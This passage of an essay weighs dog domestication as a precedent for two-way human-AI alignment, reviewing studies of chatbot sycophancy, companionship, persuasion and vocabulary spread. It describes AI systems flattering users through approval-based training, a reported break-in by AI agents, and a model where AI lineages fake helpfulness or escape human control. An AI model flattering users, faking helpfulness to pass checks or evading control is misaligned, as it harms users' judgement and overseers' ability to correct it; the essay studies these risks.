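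People can pick up accuracy from an algorithm in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was going right, alongside three simple algorithms. With an accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With one that overestimated by 25 points, their own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. The two effects were equally large relative to where people started, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. People may therefore be poor judges of how much a biased system has changed them.

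### How training on approval produces flattery

In that experiment, the researchers chose what the network learned from. Companies that build chatbots often train them on people's approval.

1. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Users also supply ratings when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Engineers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, set so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
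3. They adjust the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.
4. The company releases the new version, and fresh ratings from users can feed into the next round.

The third step can turn people's mild preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60 per cent of the time. The two answers' scores then differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If λ is the weight of the penalty and training finds the best trade-off, it multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.41/λ). If the chatbot flattered half the time before this step, a heavy penalty (λ = 1) raises the rate to 60 per cent, the same rate at which people chose flattery. A light penalty (λ = 0.1) multiplies the odds by about 58, and the chatbot flatters 98 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented,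 and companies can also reward accuracy or train directly against flattery.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models endorsed users' past or proposed actions 48 per cent more often than human advisers did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from cases where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these. Given statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, they endorsed the act in 47 per cent of cases.

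These percentages leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the everyday requests, the typical model gave only about 885 answers that did either, so the figures describe the minority of cases where the model took a clear position. The Reddit comparison is also harsher than it looks, because the team selected posts where the human verdict was "wrong", so any disagreement counts against the model. Still, it is hard to excuse endorsing a forged signature as a difference of opinion.

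The survey does not show that ratings caused the sycophancy. Showing that would require comparing the same model before and after training on ratings. Cheng and colleagues argue only that such training has probably already pushed models towards appeasing users.

### How users respond to being agreed with

Sycophancy would do little harm if people discounted it. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether they do. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

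In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been affirmed. These effects did not depend on whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI, although they trusted the AI less.

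The participants also preferred the replies that affirmed them. They rated these replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. Preferences like these are used in the first step of training. If a company trains on them, the next version will agree more, and its users will have still more reason to think they were right.

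The researchers didn't include a neutral reply for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiments therefore can't separate the harm done by affirmation from the good done by criticism. In the live study, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The team also measured participants' intentions just after one conversation, not what they later did. The evidence is strong that sycophancy changes judgement but only indirect that it damages relationships.

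### The two campaigns over GPT-4o

The same mechanism appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of the model praising plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A BBC headline cited by Cheng and colleagues called the update "dangerously" sycophantic.

OpenAI said in early May that it had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users had gone well before the release, although some of its testers thought the model's manner was slightly off. This is more direct evidence than the survey of 11 models, because the company changed the training and sycophancy increased. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the explanation is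 its own diagnosis and not the result of a controlled test.

Users pushed the model one way with quick thumbs-up ratings of single answers, then pushed it back by publicly criticising its overall behaviour. The company had to decide which kind of feedback counted as "what people want".

The second campaign, by contrast, aimed to keep a model available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested, some describing the loss of a companion. OpenAI restored the older model to paying subscribers within days. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite renewed protests, saying only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

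The protests are good evidence that some people had become attached to a particular model within little more than a year. They cannot show how common this was, since people who didn't mind the change had no reason to write about it. They also don't show that the attachment was bad for them. As in the "hijack" reading of dogs' appeal, a warm and attentive manner may have triggered responses that evolved for relating to other people.

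### Four weeks with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a less self-selected group in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

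The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Neither change is much evidence of the chatbots' effects, because the trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both.

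People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less, even after the team adjusted for where they started. The differences were small, and the strongest link, with dependence, was 0.10 on a five-point scale. Participants chose how much time to spend, so the trial cannot show whether heavy use made people lonelier or people whose month was going badly talked to the chatbot more.

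Randomly assigning people to voice or text should make the effects of each clearer. With time held constant, people who used a voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though the advantage disappeared with heavy use. But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people who talked for equal times therefore leaves out the effect of the extra minutes, and may compare different kinds of people. A company deciding whether to offer the voice would need to know its total effect, including that of the extra minutes.

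*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier week-long study, did have a comparison group. It found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot, and less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. The comparison group's loneliness fell too, perhaps because answering a daily questionnaire can feel like getting attention. Both studies could be right, since a conversation may relieve loneliness that evening without changing how lonely a person is by the end of the month.

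Neither study shows any sign that the AI adapted in a lasting way. Fang and colleagues fixed each version's behavior at the start, so their study tested only how people changed.

### Persuasion, and how much of it lasts

Most of these measurements were taken within minutes or weeks, but a study of persuasion went back to its participants much later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several AI models instructed to persuade by providing information, and participants were not told which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

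| Who did the persuading | Shift in agreement, compared with a non-political chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion was closely correlated with the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were true. Participants mostly could not tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

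In a small test of people adapting to AI on purpose, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 debaters eight hours of coaching with the AI system that had beaten them. The debaters could see what the system would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. This made them more like the AI, but they became only one point more persuasive, a gain that could have been due to chance.

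In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

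In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the comparison group gave, while professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect.

One conversation can therefore still slightly affect people's views most of a year later. However, Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned the follow-up when they registered the experiments, and a result so close to zero needs to be replicated. People who use chatbots daily may also have their views shifted again before the previous effect has worn off. The study did not test whether these effects add up, because no participant had repeated conversations about the same issue over months.

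### Borrowed words

Vocabulary can be tracked over a longer period, because recordings of people talking go back to before ChatGPT. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" far more often than people do. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that words typical of chatbots were becoming more common in both. But scientists may paste a chatbot's sentences into a paper, or read from a script that a chatbot helped to write, without having picked up its vocabulary.

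For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined about 737,000 hours of unscripted podcasts. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a blend of other words whose use had followed the same path before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44 per cent more often than this estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT most favoured, 28 became more common, though the evidence was firm for only 13 of them.

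The team also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. The words were assigned at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference, at least for those few minutes. People ordinarily pick up words from one another too.

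The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell below the predicted level, by 15 per cent in science and technology. By then the word had become a well-known sign of machine writing, and people may have begun to avoid it. GPT-5, released later, also uses it much less than earlier models did, though Yakura and colleagues do not show that the model changed because of the public's reaction. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less notice, have stayed more common.

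This is the best evidence so far of a change in people that has lasted for years across a population. The change is in word choice and doesn't obviously help or harm anyone, although Yakura and colleagues worry that speech may become more uniform if everyone learns from a few companies' models.

### Gains on each side

People benefited in some of these experiments. An accurate algorithm improved their judgement of moving dots, and a companion chatbot made them less lonely for an evening. Groups of people and AI systems may also do better than AI systems alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups of AI systems revising stories lost variety, while groups that included people kept a better balance of variety and creativity. But no study here measures a person's overall gains and losses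 over a year of use. A person who gets useful advice on most days might be better off overall but still lose a friend after bad advice about one quarrel.

Benefits to the AI are even harder to measure. Training raises a reward score, but the score predicts what people will approve of, so a higher one does not show that the model is better off. A popular model runs on more computers and answers more questions, which is a little like dogs growing in number. Yet OpenAI retired GPT-4o even though it had devoted users. Whether that was a loss to GPT-4o depends on whether it had any interests, which these experiments were not designed to test.

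## Whether the dog case supports two-way AI alignment

Most proposals for two-way alignment are not based on the dog case. They usually start from how technology changes its users, as the experiments with chatbots did. Writers who compare AI with domestic animals tend to cast people as the breeders and expect the AI to do the adapting. Anyone who wants to use dogs as a precedent for two-way alignment has to combine the two arguments.

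### Proposals that start with the user

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Shen, Knearem and colleagues reviewed 411 papers and concluded that researchers often treated alignment as a fixed, one-way task. They propose two connected processes instead. "Aligning AI to humans" is the familiar work of building human values into AI systems. "Aligning humans to AI" means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI.

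Shen and colleagues use "aligning humans to AI" largely to mean helping people supervise AI, not having them adopt its values. They want people to learn how AI works, to practise dealing with its failures in simulations, and to have dashboards that warn them when a system misbehaves. They also argue that people's values change as they use AI, so developers have to keep updating their systems to match. Their argument is about people and their tools rather than animals. A supporter of one-way alignment could accept most of it, because the AI still has to fit human values.

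In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue from human psychology that someone who talks to a companion chatbot for months may come to want different things, and may judge the chatbot more kindly because she is fond of it. Alignment researchers have usually assumed that what a person wants is stable and does not depend on the AI system. Kirk and colleagues call for "socioaffective" alignment, which takes the system's influence on its user into account. Such a system would have to balance what its user wants now against what is good for her later, leave her able to make her own choices, and not displace her human relationships.

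Kirk and colleagues think it largely does not matter whether the AI reciprocates, because a relationship that exists only in a person's mind can still change that person. Their proposal is therefore about influence in both directions, and they do not claim that the AI gains anything or that people owe it anything.

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, come closer to the dog case. They place AI in a long history of people coevolving with other species, industrial machines and digital technology. Their main example, though, is the recommender system, such as the software that suggests the next video. People's choices become its training data, its suggestions affect what people choose next, and those choices train the next version.

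"Coevolution" here means that each side keeps changing the other, whether or not anyone's genes change and even if everyone ends up worse off. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) notes that studies of these systems often reach contradictory results, and recommends measuring a system's effects each time a company retrains it. Glickman and Sharot followed a bias from people to a network and back, but measured only one round.

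### Proposals that appeal to symbiosis

Some writers on AI do borrow from biology, but their usual word is "symbiosis", by which they generally mean something like mutualism. Biologists use the word for any close and lasting association between species, including parasitism, so calling a relationship symbiotic does not show that both sides gain.

In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies in the transition to artificial general intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that an AI system that always tried to do what its operators wanted would be dangerous even if it worked perfectly, because it would give them enormous power that somebody would eventually abuse. If democracies allow such systems at all, he suggested, they should develop them as a social project spanning generations and aim for AI that lives in symbiosis with people rather than simply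 obeying them. His objection to one-way alignment is political and does not depend on how any animal came to live with people.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask more of people in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. They expect AI eventually to far exceed human intelligence and doubt that such a system would or should keep conventional human values, so they argue that people and AI would have to shape new values together. For example, people would have to respect the privacy of AI systems, and AI systems would have to be altruistic and keep people safe.

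They base their idea of how AI might come to care on the mammalian family. They argue that moral feeling began with care for offspring and spread to mates, kin and larger groups, and that developers should build something similar by giving AI a sense of self and the capacity for empathy. They also want people to keep the final decision, which is hard to combine with people and AI writing values jointly. If people and a superintelligent system disagree about a value, either people can overrule the system and the arrangement is still largely one-way, or they can't and the final decision isn't theirs.

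In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. In it, the company asks what it and Claude owe each other and leaves the answer open. It commits to explaining its reasoning to Claude, seeking Claude's views on major decisions that affect it, and giving it more autonomy as trust increases. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It is unusual for a company to treat an AI as something it might have obligations to. But Anthropic wrote the terms and trains the model that is supposed to accept them, and it acknowledges the imbalance of power in the document.

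The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) go furthest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, asking whether people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on the pair as a unit. They compare this to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced the complex cells of animals and plants, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* explains.

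That would require much more than mutual influence. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. At present, parents do not pass on AI systems to their children as they do genes. heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that Rainey and Hochberg point to AI's existing influence on how people choose partners. This could in principle affect human genes, but even useful variants spread too slowly among people for any such change to be common yet.

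### Writers who compare AI with domestic animals

David Shapiro's Substack essay *The "Domestication Hypothesis" of Artificial Intelligence* makes the most enthusiastic use of the dog case. Shapiro compares a newly trained language model to a wolf, capable but not oriented towards anyone. Companies then train it on people's preferences, and individuals, businesses, armed forces and governments drop the models they dislike. Over many versions, this selects for models that are useful, cheap, fast and eager to be used, much as people kept friendly, useful wolves. He expects the result to be permanent, as he thinks it was with dogs. Thousands of rounds of selection would fix AI's orientation towards people before it could pursue goals of its own, so the problem of controlling it would never arise.

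The dog case does not support this confidence. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs and live without people, so an orientation towards people can weaken once people stop selecting for it. Dogs also still bite people. Selection for usefulness has not prevented serious misbehaviour by AI either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 700 AI agents in a test at OpenAI helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shapiro could answer that developers will select against such behaviour after the break-in, but his argument requires selection to succeed before the systems become dangerous.

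An essay on the website Human Progress uses the comparison more cautiously. It responds to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition between companies and armed forces will subject AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. The essay argues that domestication is a better model than natural selection in the wild. Breeders have selected against aggression in dogs, so most dogs are friendly. The essay defines an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it counts AI as domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release.

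Friederich and the philosopher Maarten Boudry make the same argument in *The selfish machine?* They accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision. The argument is consistent with Friederich's proposal for symbiosis, because it describes how people select AI systems now and the proposal is a goal for more powerful systems later.

The Human Progress essay also acknowledges that domestication is incomplete, since cattle still kick when people try to slaughter them. It recommends going further with AI, and its ideal is an animal in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it. It argues that AI systems should never resist being switched off or reprogrammed, which is the opposite of two-way adaptation. The writers who take domestication most seriously as a model for AI are describing successful one-way alignment.

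### The argument from dogs

Someone who wanted to use dogs to defend two-way alignment could argue as follows.

1. Dogs and people became good partners by adapting to each other.
2. People and AI systems resemble people and early dogs in the ways that matter: they are different kinds of mind, they are in close contact, and each influences the other.
3. People and AI systems are therefore more likely to become good partners if both adapt than if people only fit AI to goals they already have.

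The table applies the four questions to dogs and, for comparison, to cattle, honeyguides and present AI systems.

| Question | Dogs | Cattle | Honeyguides | Present AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it change because of people? | Yes, genetically | Yes, genetically | Probably, by evolving to guide people | Yes, through training |
| Did people change because of it? | In customs and feelings; no known genetic change | In customs, and in genes for digesting milk | In customs, such as local calls | In judgements, vocabulary and attachments |
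| Did both gain? | Dogs gained in numbers; people's net gain is uncertain | Cattle gained in numbers, though many live badly; people gained food and caught diseases | Probably, since birds get wax and people get honey | Some people gain; unclear whether an AI can |
| Who controlled the terms? | Mostly people, though most living dogs choose their own mates | People, who decide when each animal dies | Neither side alone | Mostly companies, with some influence from users |

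The table weakens the first step of the argument, because most of the demonstrable adaptation was in dogs. This fits one-way alignment at least as well as two-way alignment.

Cattle domestication has the best evidence of genetic change on both sides, but hardly anyone would call the relationship between farmers and cattle a model of partnership.

Honeyguides are a better precedent for partnership than dogs, since neither the birds nor people can force the other to take part. But a honeyguide is free because it finds its own food and mates without people. Current AI systems depend on companies for their computers, their training and their continued operation. An AI system as independent as a honeyguide would worry most safety researchers, so supporters of two-way alignment cannot simply use honeyguides as their model instead of dogs.

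The third question is the hardest to apply. Lo and Zhao suggest one way to define something like fitness for AI. Model lineages vary through training, compete for computing power and money, and replicate when companies deploy more copies, so a lineage does well if it leaves more running copies. With this definition, we can ask whether helping people would spread among AI systems, but it measures only replication, not welfare.

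The argument's conclusion also follows only weakly from its premises, because enemies can adapt to each other too. Rats adapted to living on people's stored food, and people adapted with traps, poison and cats. Mutual adaptation made dogs and people partners only where something else made cooperation benefit both.

### What dogs can still teach

Dogs remain a good example of how shaping another kind of mind can change the people who shape it. Arctic hunters reorganised their hunting and travel around their dogs, and Haraway had to learn to give signals her dog could follow. Something similar has happened faster with chatbots, whose users have picked up some of their vocabulary and become attached to particular models.

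The practical lesson for developers is that people's standards for judging an AI system will be somewhat different in five years. The experiments with chatbots are more direct evidence of this than the dog case. The dog case suggests how long such changes can last, because some peoples have organised their lives around dogs for thousands of years.

Dogs also show that trust can grow without a full plan. However domestication began, nobody in the Ice Age could have written down what a good dog would be. This is encouraging to anyone who doubts that developers could list all human values before building a powerful system. Developers might instead proceed in small steps and correct each one after seeing how people and the system respond.

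But the early steps with wolves were slow, and their failures were local. A tame wolf that turned on a child was a disaster for one family, and other people could kill it or drive it off. An update to a popular chatbot reaches a huge number of people at once, and the next update may follow within weeks. Developers can copy the slow approach by releasing a system to a few people first. This helps, but the flattering update to GPT-4o did well in a small trial.

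### Where the comparison flatters

Dogs are one of the successes, so judging mutual adaptation by dogs overlooks the cases that failed. People may also have lived closely with the fox buried in Jordan, Australia's camp dingoes and the wolves of Stora Karlsö, but none of these founded a domestic population. Most attempts that ended badly probably left no trace.

As a defender of the comparison could point out, one success is enough to show that a dangerous animal can become safe company. But it doesn't show how likely success is, or whether AI has the features that made it possible with wolves.

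Another problem is that a trait can win affection without being a sign of care. Dogs may owe some of their appeal to an old parental response in humans, and a chatbot can win affection with warm words alone. Kirk and colleagues quote the chief executive of Replika, a maker of companion chatbots, who asked how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and "never criticises you". They use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm its user's long-term well-being.

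Shapiro argues that users reject outright flattery and that the market selects for models that help. Dogs offer some support for this, because working dogs had to do more than please. A hunter soon found out whether his dog could find game, however appealing it looked. The equivalent for AI would be to judge a chatbot's advice by its results months later. Thumbs-up ratings of single answers are closer to choosing a puppy by its face, and people in experiments on sycophancy rated the flattering answers higher.

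People also set most of the terms of their relationship with dogs, sometimes to the dogs' harm, as pedigree breeding shows. Calling the result mutual adaptation hides this imbalance. Zeng and colleagues give a reason to care about it beyond fairness to animals. They argue that how people have treated other living things will influence how a superintelligent AI sees humans. If so, the treatment of cattle and bulldogs matters as well as the treatment of well-loved family dogs.

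A supporter of human control would reply that this unequal control is why the dog is a good model. They would argue that people need to be able to correct AI systems or switch them off as long as nobody can verify what the systems value, and that such control is compatible with duties of care. This is a good defence of control, but it means giving up the claim that dogs are a precedent for humans and AI systems setting terms together.

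An AI company also has some control over its users, which a dog breeder does not have over a dog's owners. The company decides how a chatbot behaves, what users see, which feedback counts, what the service costs and when a model is withdrawn. Wolves did not choose the shape of human settlements, and dog breeders could not redesign a buyer's household whenever they liked. A company that controls both the chatbot and the conditions under which people use it can make the two sides "adapt to each other" in whatever way suits its business.

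Users do have some power, as the two campaigns over GPT-4o showed, and they can switch to a rival. Governments can also set rules. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) includes such checks in its proposal for "conditional mutualism under governance". People and AI would depend on each other only within limits, institutions would let people challenge decisions, and changes would be reversible. These conditions are sensible, but they come from political thought about how to limit the powerful, and the relationship between wolves and people had nothing like them.

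### When helping people pays

The dog case may be most useful for asking why friendliness spread among dogs and whether anything similar would make helpfulness spread among AI systems. Lo and Zhao start from the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 remark that machines would probably treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Their model shows that dependence is not enough. If every AI lineage shares the benefits of a thriving human population, a lineage that helps people is at a disadvantage to rivals that get the same benefits without helping. Helping spreads only if people reward the lineages that help.

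In the model, each AI instance (a running copy) either helps people, at some cost to its own replication, or uses everything to copy itself. The instances of a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all, and people then restore some of them. Let p be the probability of such a failure in each AI generation, and c the fraction of its copies that an instance gives up by helping. Let s be how accurately people direct their repairs to the instances that helped, from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), and h the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of people's ability to repair it. Lo and Zhao's conditions imply that selection favours lineages that help with probability

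p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or never, if this is below zero. (It cannot exceed 1.) Helping works like insurance, since a lineage pays in ordinary times and collects after a failure. Suppose failures happen in 5 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent of an instance's copies. If people target repairs perfectly and the lineage cannot repair itself, it does best by helping half the time. If accuracy falls below about 74 per cent, selection favours no help at all. The same happens, even with perfect targeting, once the lineage can do about 53 per cent as much as people to repair itself.

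Dogs probably met both conditions for long periods. Most depended on people for food, and people could usually tell a dog that barked at strangers from one that bit the children. An advanced AI system might meet neither condition, because it could learn to maintain itself and could seem helpful to people who couldn't check its work. Checking also takes effort, and everyone benefits from well-behaved AI whether or not they check it, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others.

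Lo and Zhao also find that strict control can backfire. In one example, helping reduces a lineage's copies by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent, and the people who judge the systems make a mistake 10 per cent of the time. Real helpfulness then wins only if the penalty for failing the check is between about 12 and 56 per cent of an instance's copies. If the penalty is lighter, systems lose fewer copies by not helping and being penalised than by helping. If it is heavier, helpful systems lose so many copies when people misjudge them that faking becomes the better strategy.

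The effects of control can also fade afterwards. If helping lowers a system's fitness by 5 per cent and people stop distinguishing helpful systems from others, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 per cent, of its starting value within 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as one human generation. This change is equivalent to going feral, but much faster than any that happened in dingoes.

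The model has important limits, most of which Lo and Zhao acknowledge. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. It also leaves out the companies that currently decide which AI systems to copy, and a company can choose a helpful system even when an unhelpful one would be cheaper to run. But the model replaces a vague hope about dogs with conditions that people can examine. For a partnership with AI, people would have to be able to tell real help from the appearance of it, and AI systems would have to keep depending on people.

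### Adapting by giving up influence

The most serious objection to two-way alignment is that people might adapt too well. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, government and culture through a series of small steps, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile AI. These systems have tended to serve people partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation, and they depend on people less as AI supplies more of both. Each step may look like sensible adaptation, as when an office stops training juniors for work that an AI does better.

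Lo and Zhao offer a simple model of one such mechanism. People can keep their own skills, which puts them at some disadvantage, or rely on AI, which works well until it fails. They do best to stay independent for a share of the time equal to the chance of an AI failure divided by the disadvantage of independence. Suppose that this disadvantage is 30 per cent, and that AI fails in 0.2 per cent of its generations, with 50 AI generations to each human one. The chance of at least one failure per human generation is then 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, so the best share is about 32 per cent. In the same example, people would need to stay independent 40 per cent of the time to keep enough control over AI. The more reliable AI becomes, the less reason people have to keep the skills that let them correct it.

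The model describes change through births and inheritance, which is far too slow to matter here. But people copy habits from one another quickly, and the same trade-off could apply to an accountant deciding whether to check the figures by hand.

A society that went down this path would satisfy a loose definition of two-way alignment, since people and the AI would have adapted to each other, and people might even be content. Zeng and colleagues' proposal is the most exposed to this problem because it asks people to change their values together with the AI. If an AI system has helped shape the values by which people judge it, their approval is weaker evidence that it is good for them.

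Dogs adapted to a more powerful partner, multiplied, and mostly lost the ability to live without people. Anyone who recommends this relationship as a model for AI should say whether people would be in the human's position or the dog's. The merger that Rainey and Hochberg describe also raises the worry that people could become the dependent partner. According to a statement about their article on idw, a German science news service, many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That stability would do little to make up for people losing their say.

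Supporters of two-way alignment have a good answer, since the best versions are designed to prevent this. The human side of Shen and colleagues' programme consists largely of teaching people to question and stop AI systems, so people who followed it would gain influence. Kirk and colleagues make the user's autonomy a central concern and suggest helping people notice patterns in their relationships with AI that they would not endorse on reflection. That is a reasonable way to separate harmful influence from the harmless kind, since we don't usually object when friends and teachers shape our values. But this test would be difficult to apply to someone whose idea of what to endorse had also changed.

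The warning about disempowerment is open to challenge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption might not hold, because people who found they were losing control could slow the technology down, as the users who protested about GPT-4o slowed one company's plans. The danger also exists without two-way alignment. If every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners could still replace other people's work and stop needing their consent, which was Friederich's reason for looking beyond obedience.

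### Two-way alignment without dogs

The main arguments for two-way alignment don't depend on the dog case. The experiments on biased judgements and flattery found that what people want changes as they use AI, so a system designed around fixed preferences will stop matching what they want. People who supervise AI need skills that most of them don't have. AI that obeys perfectly could give a few people too much power. If some AI systems turn out to have interests, it will matter how people treat them.

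A supporter of one-way alignment can accept most of this. Developers could update an AI's goals as people's considered preferences change, train its users, and spread control among many institutions, and the AI would still be the one that had to fit people. Supporters of two-way alignment could welcome the same measures, so the disagreement on these points is partly about terminology.

The main disagreement is over whether AI systems should ever help set the terms of their relationship with people, as Zeng and colleagues expect and Anthropic's constitution tentatively allows. The answer depends on whether such systems have interests, whether people can trust what they say about those interests, and what people would risk by listening. The dog case helps little with these questions. Dogs clearly have interests, but people have rarely let them help set the terms, and a dog that did so could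 never have taken control of the household.
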